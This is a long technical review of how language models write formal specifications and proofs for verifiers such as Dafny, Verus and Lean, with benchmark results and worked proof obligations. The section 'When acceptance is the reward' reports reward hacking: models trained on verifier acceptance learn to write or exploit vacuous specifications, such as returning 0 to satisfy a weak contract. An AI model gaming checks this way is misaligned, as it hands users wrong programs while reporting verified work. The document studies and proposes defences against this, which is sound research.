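The benchmark has 581 Codeforces problems. For each, a model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus within 75 minutes and for at most $2.50. The model could run Verus and test its draft on three examples. The researchers then ran the specification on hidden tests of all four kinds, averaging more than 200 per problem. Many of these tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

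Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, reached between 21% and 26%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and correct outputs. The difference of about 19 points comes from specifications that accept everything they should, but also accept an invalid input or a wrong output. One problem, for example, requires two numbers to have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which admits 3 and 6.

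A model can understand a problem and still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly and that have a single correct output for each input. It solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. In three attempts at writing specifications for the full benchmark, it succeeded on 76% of the problems at least once but on only 35% all three times.

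GPT-5.3-Codex was unreliable at reviewing its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that were well-formed but had failed a test. This result comes from one model reviewing itself, so it may not hold for model judges in general.

The form in which a model states what is acceptable also matters. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares writing a test suite with writing a predicate, the general condition that an acceptable answer must meet. If a program must return the position of a largest number in 3, 7, 7, counting from 0, both 1 and 2 are right. A test that expects only 1 rejects a correct program that returns 2, while the condition "no element is larger than the one at this position" accepts both answers.

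The models' test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models had invented requirements that the text did not contain. The test inputs were good, but the models computed the expected outputs badly. Once the expected outputs were corrected, the suites still caught 94% of wrong programs. When the same models wrote the predicate, they scored about 0.99 on F1, which combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1. This favours asking a model for a postcondition over asking it for a list of expected outputs.

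Chen and colleagues also planted errors for models to find, and the models detected a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. A reviewer can question what is on the page but has to work out independently what is missing. The same difficulty should apply to a missing condition in a contract, although that omission makes the specification too weak rather than too strict.

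The Rocq study's scores are much lower, with 28% for the best model, but they partly measure the prover's ability. A specification passed only if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that it accepted the correct output in every test case, so a failure could mean a bad specification or a weak prover. Even the specifications that the researchers had written and reviewed themselves scored only 30%. The models also saw a working program with each requirement, so they did not depend on the text alone.

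### Lean statements and newer models

Zhang and colleagues measured how often well-formed statements are also faithful. They gave 227 theorems from university textbooks to an agent built on GPT-5.2, which had to state each theorem in Lean without proving it. The agent could look up definitions, request a draft from a specialised translator and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the statements as well-formed, meaning that they compiled. Only 57.7% both compiled and had the right meaning according to two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tolmach and Klaus quote the figures from an earlier version of the study with 400 entries, which were 89.5% and 60.5%.

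Human reviewers largely agreed with the judges. They confirmed 111 of 116 accepted statements as faithful, including some from a second system. Of the agent's 67 statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges, they found 54 unfaithful. Translation errors therefore account for about 24 of the 29.5 percentage points between the compile rate and the acceptance rate.

Lean's error messages led to more accepted statements but also widened this gap. Without any tools, 54 of the 227 statements compiled and the judges accepted 45. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed with the judges rose from 9 to 76. An error message shows that Lean cannot process a statement, and the model can fix that without restoring the statement's meaning. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the results that took one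 or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 or more. Harder theorems take longer, which probably explains part of the difference.

Newer models did far better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same theorems to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a single pass without tools. Of the statements they wrote, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% from each model. Under the same conditions, it had accepted 20.7% of its own statements.

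Most of the remaining rejections appear to be the judge's mistakes. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of the 54 to translation errors. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

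```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

If m and f are both 10%, real errors make up 79% of the rejections when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% when 1% are. As translators improve, a larger share of the rejections made by a judge of fixed quality are therefore mistakes by the judge.

The error rate of the new models is unknown, because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own output. Even so, a rise from 21% to 83% suggests that the Verus results, which come from older models, understate what current models can do.

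Textbook theorems and contest problems, however, are unusually complete because their writers tried to leave nothing open. Even so, 18 of the 227 theorems were false as written, had lost necessary context or used an undefined term. Everyday requests leave out much more, and these benchmarks do not measure how often a model correctly guesses what a particular person means. GPT-6 Astra may correctly write the postcondition for either reading of "remove duplicates", but the words alone give it no more evidence than they gave GPT-4 about which reading the person wants.

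## From specification to verdict: what the checker contributes

Once a specification exists, whether the program meets it is a purely formal question. For `Largest`, the formulas a verifier has to prove are short enough to derive by hand.

### Deriving the proof obligations

Let n be the length of the list, and let I(i, m) stand for the loop's three invariants together:

```
I(i, m):  1 ≤ i ≤ n
          and for all k with 0 ≤ k < i:  a[k] ≤ m
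          and there is a k with 0 ≤ k < i and a[k] = m
```

The number of passes the loop will make is not known in advance, so the verifier checks a single pass that could be any of them. Course slides from the University of Washington describe the method. The verifier first checks that the invariant holds on arrival at the loop. It then discards all facts about the variables that the loop changes, here `i` and `m`, and assumes only the invariant and the loop condition. It goes through the body once and checks that the invariant holds again. For the code after the loop, it assumes the invariant and the negation of the loop condition.

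Assignments disappear through substitution. For I(i, m) to hold after `i := i + 1`, I(i + 1, m) must hold before it. An `if` gives one formula for each branch. Working backwards through the body, the verifier arrives at two formulas for the pass and five in total:

```
Start:          n > 0  implies  I(1, a[0])
Pass, replace:  I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] > m  implies  I(i + 1, a[i])
Pass, keep:     I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] ≤ m  implies  I(i + 1, m)
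End:            I(i, m) and i ≥ n  implies  both postconditions
Termination:    I(i, m) and i < n  implies  0 ≤ n − (i + 1) < n − i
```

Since I has three parts and there are two postconditions, these lines contain twelve separate obligations. Dafny adds checks on array bounds. No loops or assignments remain, only statements about numbers, all of which are true. In the "keep" case, for example, a[i] is at most m, so m is still at least as large as every element seen so far and still occurs among them.

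According to Purdue University's *Loop Invariants and Introduction to Dafny* (2025), all of this is mechanical except finding the invariant, which can be too strong or too weak. "m is the largest number in the whole list" would give the postcondition immediately, but it is too strong because for the list 3, 7 it is false at the start, when m is 3. "1 ≤ i ≤ n" is true at the start and stays true after every pass, but it is too weak because it implies nothing about m.

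### One wrong comparison

Suppose the author types `a[i] < m` instead of `a[i] > m`. The formulas for the start, the end and termination do not contain this comparison, so they remain true. The other two become:

```
Pass, replace:  I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] < m  implies  I(i + 1, a[i])
Pass, keep:     I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] ≥ m  implies  I(i + 1, m)
```

Both are false. For the "keep" case, suppose the list is 3, 7, with i = 1 and m = 3. The left side holds, because 3 is the largest of the first i elements and 7 is at least 3. The right side requires 7 ≤ 3. Dafny reports that the loop might not maintain the `forall` invariant, and on request it prints values of this kind as a counterexample. It reports no error for the `exists` invariant, since m is still always one of the elements. The programmer therefore learns that m comes from the list but is sometimes too small, as happens when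 a loop computes the smallest number instead of the largest.

Typing `>=` instead of `>` would leave every formula true, because replacing m with an equal number changes nothing.

A counterexample describes one pass, which may not occur in any real run. If the code is correct but the author forgets the `exists` invariant, the formula for the end fails. With the one-element list 3, i = 1 and m = 9, the remaining invariants hold, but 9 is not in the list. The program never reaches this state because m starts at 3, but the verifier discarded that fact at the loop and no invariant restored it. The fix is a stronger invariant, and a person or model that treats the error as a bug in the program will look for a fault in correct code.

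### Accepted, refuted or unknown

To check an obligation, a verifier such as Dafny or Verus uses its solver to search for values that would make the obligation false. If the solver proves that none exist, the obligation holds. The verifier accepts the program once the solver has proved every obligation. If the solver finds such values, it has refuted the obligation. It may also stop without an answer or run out of time, in which case the obligation could be true or false.

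Unknown results are common because some obligations are too hard for any solver. Those that multiply variables together can be especially difficult. For example, the claim that x³ + y³ + z³ never equals 42 for integers x, y and z is false, but the counterexample mathematicians found in 2019 consists of three 17-digit numbers. A theorem from 1970 implies that no method can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has integer solutions.

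Assumptions that begin with "for all" are another source of difficulty, because each stands for infinitely many facts and the solver has to choose which ones to use. In the original "replace" case, the solver supposes that some earlier element a[k] is larger than a[i]. It then uses the assumption to get a[k] ≤ m, which is a contradiction because m is less than a[i]. The choice is easy because a[k] already occurs in the formula. In a larger proof, the term the solver needs may not occur in the formula, and the solver can spend its time on thousands of useless instances. A programmer can help by adding an assertion that mentions the missing term.

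"For all" also makes it harder to tell refuted from unknown. The solver often cannot confirm that its values satisfy every instance of an assumption, so it returns them as a candidate counterexample, and Dafny's error messages use the word "might". Running the program on the candidate input can show whether the counterexample is real, as it does for the list 3, 7.

Small edits can also change a verdict from accepted to unknown. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers recalled that whole-program proofs with Z3 were too brittle because minor code changes broke them. When a proof fails in a proof assistant, the script usually stops at an unproved step, which does not refute the statement.

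### The verify-repair loop

Everything the verifier needs beyond the program and the contract is also text that a language model can write: loop invariants, assertions, lemmas (statements that the checker proves once and later proofs can use) and proof scripts. The checker filters these proposals. If a model proposes "m is the largest number in the whole list" as an invariant, the formula for the start fails and the model has to try again. In its simplest form, with the program and specification fixed, the cycle looks like this:

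```
given: specification S, program P, budget of N rounds
draft := the model's first proof that P meets S
repeat N times:
    if draft changes S or P, or assumes something without proof:
        message := "not allowed"
    else:
        verdict, message := checker(S, P, draft)
        if verdict is "accepted": return draft
    draft := the model's next proof, given S, P, draft and message
return "no proof found"
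```

As in LLM-Modulo, the loop returns only what the checker has accepted. The test at the start of each round stops the model from succeeding by changing the task. A result of "no proof found" does not show whether P meets S.

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop for data structures in Rust, such as a ring buffer, which stores a queue in a fixed block of memory and wraps around at the end. The model receives the code and a set of unit tests, and writes up to four kinds of annotation: a mathematical description of the stored data, the invariants of the data structure, the contracts and the proof hints. Each call produces three samples, and VeriStruct keeps the one that lets Verus verify the most functions. It then allows up to five rounds of repair, matching each error message to instructions written for that type of error.

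For the ring buffer, the model wrote that adding an element succeeds exactly when `is_full` is false. The idea was right, but `is_full` is executable code, which Verus does not allow in a contract. The error message led to instructions for fixing this kind of mistake, and the model wrote a purely logical version of the function to use instead.

Using OpenAI's o1, VeriStruct verified 128 of 129 functions and completed 10 of 11 data structures. A plain loop that returned the error message to the same model, also limited to 13 calls, verified 52 functions. Claude Code, a general coding agent running the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, verified 102.

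The model also writes the contracts here, so repeated repair could end in very weak contracts. The tests make this less likely, because the model may not change them and Verus has to prove their assertions from the contracts without running the code. When Verus cannot prove an assertion in a test, VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen the postcondition of the method called just before that assertion. A contract can still be too weak in situations the tests do not cover.

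### Proofs for existing systems

In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) tested models on larger software. They took 849 functions from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system, and removed the proofs. The model had to write a new proof for each function without changing the code or the specification. On average, a task came with 498 lines of specification, and the developers' original proof was 54 lines long. Only about one of those lines was a loop invariant, and most of the rest were assertions and lemmas, so `Largest` is not typical of such systems.

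Each model worked with a general coding agent that could run Verus any number of times. All but the most expensive model also worked with an agent that Yang and colleagues had designed for Verus, with a limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes.

| Model | General coding agent | Agent designed for Verus |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
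| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not tested |

The specialised agent improved results for the weaker models but worsened them for the stronger ones. VeriStruct's large advantage over a plain loop, measured with o1, may therefore shrink or disappear with newer models.

Memorizing published proofs does not explain the models' high scores. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the functions in Atmosphere, one of the systems, whose code was not public when the models were trained. Models also completed 33 proofs that an operating system's developers had not yet finished.

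For 460 of the functions, the normal tasks helped the models by including the statements, but not the proofs, of lemmas the developers had used. When Yang and colleagues removed these statements, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on these functions fell only from 92% to 87%, but its average cost rose to $52 per function, compared with about $14 across the normal tasks. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, it proved 41% of the functions at an average cost of $96. In one case it stopped trying after the cost passed $500.

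The controller is hard to verify because its proofs need inductive invariants, which are statements that each step preserves. A statement can be true in every reachable state and still not be inductive. Suppose x starts at 0 and each step adds 2. Then x is never 7, but "x is not 7" is not inductive, since it is true when x is 5 and false after the next step. "x is even" is inductive, and it implies that x is not 7. Often the only way to prove a goal is to prove a stronger statement, and both Claude models had trouble finding that statement.

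Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs were also long, with a median of 24 added lines compared with 9 for the human experts. Many of the lines were unnecessary. The models often added facts in case Verus needed them, then relied on Verus to check the proof. A sound checker makes this safe, though the proofs use more computation and are harder to read.

The models behind the VeruSAGE scores are about a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved every obligation in the Djinnlang experiments, and by August 2026 Anthropic had a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was about 13 million lines long and mostly machine-written.

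### How many rounds?

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers a formula for deciding when to stop a verify-repair loop. It models the work as four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and solving the obligations. In this model, each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, regardless of what happened before. The system repeats a stage until it succeeds and never returns to an earlier one.

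The expected number of attempts E at one stage follows from a short calculation. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ the system is then back where it started:

```
E = 1 + (1 − δ)·E,  so  E = 1/δ
```

Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 for δ = 0.5 and about 13 for δ = 0.3. If δ is greater than zero, the loop eventually succeeds with probability 1.

The mathematics of the average is correct, but the paper has no evidence that real systems behave this way. Its 90,000 simulated trials used no language model or verifier. They are random numbers drawn from the same probability model as the formula, which is why they agree with it. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice and leave tests with real language models to future work.

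The paper also gives a formula for the risk of a long run, meant for setting time limits, but it underestimates that risk. As the number of attempts grows, the formula's estimate falls as fast as the chance that every attempt fails, but a run is also unfinished after one, two or three successes. For δ = 0.5, the chance of needing more than 20 attempts is about 0.13%, while the formula gives less than 0.001%.

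A fixed δ is doubtful because tasks differ in difficulty, and the hard ones dominate the mean number of attempts. If half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1, the mean is about 22 attempts, whereas a fixed δ of 0.5 would give 8. If the program is wrong and the loop is not allowed to change it, or if no program can meet the specification, δ is zero and the loop would run forever.

Error messages can raise a model's chance of success on later attempts. In the VeruSAGE tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first attempt was correct on only 3% of tasks, but it eventually solved 81%. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, 14 attempts, about the model's average on the hardest project, would succeed only 35% of the time. In VeriStruct, however, the number of verified functions sometimes fell because a new specification broke functions that Verus had already verified.

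Some loops stop making progress. Fiducia's developers describe four days of work with Claude on a Rocq proof. On its fourth approach, Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of supporting material, then kept producing scripts that nearly worked but never compiled cleanly. A team can use 4/δ as a first guess for its budget, but records of how its own tasks succeed and fail are a better basis for deciding when to stop.

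### The Move borrow checker

The largest of these projects, apart from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, concerns Move, a language for programs that manage money on blockchains such as Sui. If a Move program holds a reference to part of a stored value and then overwrites the whole value, the reference may point to something that no longer exists. The borrow checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that could leave such a reference.

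*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker and a Lean proof that programs it accepts never make such errors. Coauthor Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to produce the Lean development, which has about 39,000 lines and no gaps.

The central argument has the same form as the one for `Largest`. An invariant describes every state a running program can reach, and a proof for each kind of instruction shows that executing it preserves the invariant. Here the invariant has 35 clauses, and the proof has 41 cases and 153 lemmas. Claude suggested most of the clauses, usually after a case failed, and Sergey kept, reworded or rejected them.

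Claude was best at routine cases and at updating old proofs after a definition changed. It often chose a wrong strategy for new kinds of argument. In one case it tried to prove that all references in use at the same time are connected, which is false for references that a program creates independently. The proof failed without producing a counterexample, and Sergey had to recognise that the statement was false.

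Failed proofs also exposed two mistakes in the Lean version of the rules and one in the design. The design error made the checker reject some safe programs, and the Move team confirmed and fixed it.

The work took 27 working days, alongside Sergey's university duties. In *Verifying Move Borrow Checker in Lean* (2026), Sergey estimates that it would have taken five to six months of full-time work without AI, which is at least four times as long. This estimate is one person's judgement, based on experience with similar proofs by hand. The paper also conjectures that the cost of such projects has fallen by a factor of ten or more for an expert who keeps control of the proof's structure. Sergey's slides, *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker* (2026), put this human steering at about 30% of the total effort.

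*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a similar gain for a verified compiler. Its author, Sergey, used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce a 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours, after spending several months on a comparable one by hand. He also tried a less conventional proof with the same model, but had nothing usable after a week. The successful proof, for Move, used a 32-year-old method with many examples for a model to learn from.

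### What acceptance settles

Lean confirmed that the theorem about Move follows from the definitions, but it could not check whether the definitions describe Move. Claude had written the definition of how programs run and the statement of the theorem, and Sergey had reviewed both. To compare the rules with the real language, Sergey ran the new checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's tests and made sure that it accepted and rejected the same ones as the compiler.

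`Largest` has the same limit. If we take the version with `a[i] < m` and reverse the comparison in the `forall` invariant and the `forall` postcondition, so that both require the elements to be at least `m`, every obligation becomes true. Dafny then accepts a method called `Largest` that returns the smallest number, because the requirement is not part of any formula.

In the verify-repair loop, the checker reports errors only when parts of the formal text conflict, so it reports none if the model misreads a requirement the same way throughout. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* recommends a second loop, in which a person comments on the specification until it matches the intent.

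## Accepted proofs that establish little

The contract that made `Largest` return the smallest number was wrong, but it did determine the result. A contract can also require almost nothing of the result, and a sound checker will accept programs that meet it too. An accepted proof is vacuous if it constrains nothing of interest, either because the claim is trivial or because its assumptions are impossible to satisfy.

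### Contracts that demand almost nothing

Here is a version of `Largest` with the same weak postcondition as the earlier contract for absolute values:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

A program meant to return the largest number in a list might have a postcondition that requires only that the result be at least 0. Dafny would then accept one that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, since it only has to prove that 0 ≥ 0. The postcondition is also too strict for lists of only negative numbers, such as −3, −7, where a correct program would return −3 and violate it.

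The author could also leave out the `ensures` line. Dafny then has nothing to prove about the result, and acceptance rules out only some crashes and endless loops. Adding a postcondition that is true of every number, such as `m == m`, rules out nothing more.

Impossible assumptions work differently. Suppose the contract has both of its original postconditions again, but the precondition is `a.Length < 0`. For the body that returns 0, the obligation is now:

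```
n < 0  implies  0 is the largest number in the list
```

An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. No list has a negative length, so an implication whose left side requires a negative length is true for every list, whatever is on its right side. If the impossible condition is a method's precondition, Dafny requires callers to prove it, so the mistake shows up when verified code calls the method. If only unverified code calls it, nothing reveals the problem. Tolmach and Klaus mention a related case, an invariant that holds only because the interesting state is never reached.

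### Acceptance, reference and fidelity

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate lumps together acceptance, reference and fidelity. Acceptance means that the verifier reports no error. Reference means that the program's contract mentions the specification, which their system keeps in a separate file. Fidelity means that the specification captures the requirement.

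Vempaty and colleagues arrived at the distinction while building VCG, a system of seven language-model agents that write Dafny specifications, programs and proofs. In an audit before its launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted had contracts that did not mention the separate specification. In one, the specification defined what counted as a correct result, but the contract required only that the result be zero or more, so Dafny accepted a program that returned 0. The researchers note that confirming the 27% would require the original records.

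Their test for reference looks only at names. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the postconditions of a method and S the separate specification. Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that occur in Eᵢ. The method passes if

```
n ≥ 1  and  there are an i and a p in Preds(S) with p in Ids(Eᵢ)
```

In other words, at least one postcondition has to mention something that S defines. The test needs no solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it can err in both directions. The original contract for `Largest` fails it, because its two conditions are written out in place and mention no separate definition. The following contract passes:

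```
predicate IsLargest(a: array<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures IsLargest(a, m)
```

Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They present the test as a check suited to systems that keep the specification in its own file, not as a measure of what a contract means.

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. In the first experiment, which reproduced this system, Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks of small programming tasks.

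| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Share of these with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of these that pass the reference test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 98% of the accepted HumanEval programs fail the reference test, but their proofs are not necessarily all vacuous. Most of these programs, 94.7% of the total, have no postcondition, so Dafny proved only properties such as termination and nothing general about the result. The other 3.4% have a postcondition written in place, which may be as meaningful as the original contract for `Largest`.

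The missing postconditions are also unsurprising, because the prompt did not include an instruction to write them. Its worked example is a method without a postcondition, followed by a few tests. Dafny assumes during verification that such tests pass and checks them only when the program runs. The model mostly copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the measure rather than the system, and they note that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. The design allows strong contracts, and the paper by Li and colleagues opens with a method whose postcondition fixes its result for every valid input.

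Most of the programs passed HumanEval's standard tests, including 94.2% of those without a postcondition and 80.2% of the 86 with one. Programs without a postcondition also passed more often on the other two benchmarks. This does not show that writing postconditions harms programs, since the model may write them mainly for harder problems. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 attempts passed a larger set of tests for the same HumanEval problems, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed it. For programs without a postcondition, only the tests give evidence that the answers are correct, because the proof does not cover them.

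In the second experiment, VCG had to pass the reference test. It produced Rust programs, and Vempaty and colleagues counted a program as fully verified only if Dafny had accepted every component and every component's contract had passed. They then ran hidden tests.

| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems from VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
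| Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that admits wrong answers could cause such failures, but so could a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects a program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. A correct program can also fail by running out of time. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so the two percentages do not show how often the specifications were bad.

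Passing a test suite does not show that the specification is correct either. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also met VeriContest's own criteria, which include running the postcondition on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of reference or fidelity, and both if possible, alongside any acceptance rate.

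### False steps that become true theorems

A model can also introduce vacuity when it translates a claim into Lean. For example, to check a chain of mathematical reasoning, a model can turn each step into a theorem, which a prover then tries to prove. This check works only if the model translates every false step into a false theorem.

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, describe what happened when the step ended in 51 instead. Kimina, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, produced this theorem, here with a shortened name:

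```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, but 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The theorem is true only because its assumption can never hold, as with the contract for lists of negative length, and Lean would accept 52 as well. When the step correctly ended in 45, Kimina made x a real number, for which the assumption can hold.

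To find out how common this is, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors. They divided the solutions into 12,784 steps and had GPT-5.2 alter each step so that it was false but plausible. On average, three model judges considered 97.8% of the alterations effective. In a sample of 219, human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement 95.9% of the time.

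Eight systems translated both versions of every step. A separate prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tried to prove each resulting theorem and its negation. If the theorem for a true step turns out to be false, the translator has introduced an error. If the theorem for a false step is provable, the translator has made a "silent correction". Cornish and colleagues combine these failures in one number. With N pairs of steps, it is

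```
U = ½ · (true steps whose theorem the prover refuted) / N
  + ½ · (false steps whose theorem the prover proved) / N
  + (inputs without a usable translation) / 2N
```

Apart from the few ineffective alterations, U is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations, because a weak prover can miss failures but not add them. A low U does not establish that the translations are faithful. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would have a U of zero, even though its translations kept none of the mathematics.

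All four models trained for translation made many silent corrections. Goedel, the most reliable of them on true steps, made the most on the three harder sources of problems. It still had the best overall score of the four because it rarely failed in other ways. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are a side effect of training on correct Lean. Repairing a slip during translation defeats the purpose of checking a chain of reasoning, though it may be convenient for someone who wants to prove theorems.

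They repeated the test for these four models with errors introduced by simple text rules, such as changing the last number. On the harder sources, the share of false steps for which Goedel wrote a provable theorem rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points. They suggest that cruder errors are easier to notice and repair. Part of the rise may also come from the rules sometimes leaving a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd". However, the other three models were given the same altered steps, and their rates rose by at most 5 points.

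The four general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus and Claude Opus 4.7, made fewer silent corrections than the specialised ones. They are also much larger, and their prompt included an explicit instruction not to correct mistakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialised training. They still made some silent corrections despite the instruction, as three of the following examples show.

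| False step | Theorem | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun: 2 × 54 = 108 | The theorem has the right number |
| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2: 12 = 12 | The segment has disappeared |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7: if change = paid + cost, then change = paid + cost | The conclusion is also the assumption |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus: the same equation, for natural numbers n | Division of natural numbers rounds down, so both sides are 0 |

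Only the StepFun theorem corrects the mathematics. The other three are provable because they no longer state what the step claimed, and the last one looks almost identical to the original.

### When acceptance is the reward

Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved. The earlier calculation showed that acceptance favours weak specifications even if the model never changes. Training the model on acceptance adds to this effect by changing the model itself.

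In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one requirement and gets a reward of 1 whenever the checker accepts the result. One attempt has a trivial specification, and the checker accepts it. The other seven have faithful specifications, but only two of the proofs succeed.

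```
average reward of the group:        3/8 = 0.375
trivial attempt, compared with it:  1 − 0.375 = +0.625
faithful attempts, on average:      2/7 − 0.375 ≈ −0.09
```

Training will make the trivial specification more likely and the faithful ones, taken together, less likely, so the next group will probably contain more trivial attempts. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, describes the same problem. A vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that does not, and a model that has learned to prefer vacuous specifications may need many rounds of training to find useful ones again. SpecRL therefore gives zero reward to trivial specifications and to attempts that change the program or assume something without proof. In the example, this lowers the group's average to 0.25, which puts the trivial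 attempt below average and the faithful ones slightly above it. However, this requires recognising trivial specifications, and `m >= 0` is harder to recognise as trivial than a condition that is always true.

A model can learn to exploit weak specifications even when it doesn't write them. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given contracts. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 for one that altered its contract. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which means Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

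Tan then looked at the outputs for five of these tasks. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the contract required only a result of zero or more, and the model had learned to return 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts both as "specification hacking", but only the first gives the user a wrong program. The second program is correct, even if writing it taught the model little. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

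To fix this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks from a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the requirement and how much of the solution they gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter had also removed easy tasks, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure the extent of the earlier exploitation. A larger model, trained with a penalty for changing the contract and given up to four attempts per task, later verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks.

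It is less clear how often models weaken specifications that they write themselves. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) cites two studies in which weakened specifications appeared in practice. But in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean and proved the results. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the paper found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model did the translation and the proof together. An incentive to weaken statements evidently does not affect every model on every task, though those two models are now old.

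### Fixing and testing the specification before the proof

The most direct countermeasure is to settle the specification first and to keep whoever writes the proof from changing it. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, present a system that does this for Dafny. The model receives a requirement and a specification, and has up to 20 attempts at writing a program and proof. Each attempt must pass four checks:

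1. A comparison with the original file confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still there.
2. A text filter rejects constructs that make Dafny accept a claim without proof.
3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A language model looks for tricks that the rules do not cover.

The last check is needed because a clause can stay the same word for word while a predicate it mentions is redefined to be always true. It is the only one of the four checks that relies on a model's judgement. The first check looks only for missing clauses, so it misses added preconditions, which also weaken a contract. The rules of the accompanying benchmark close this gap by forbidding any change to the given specification.

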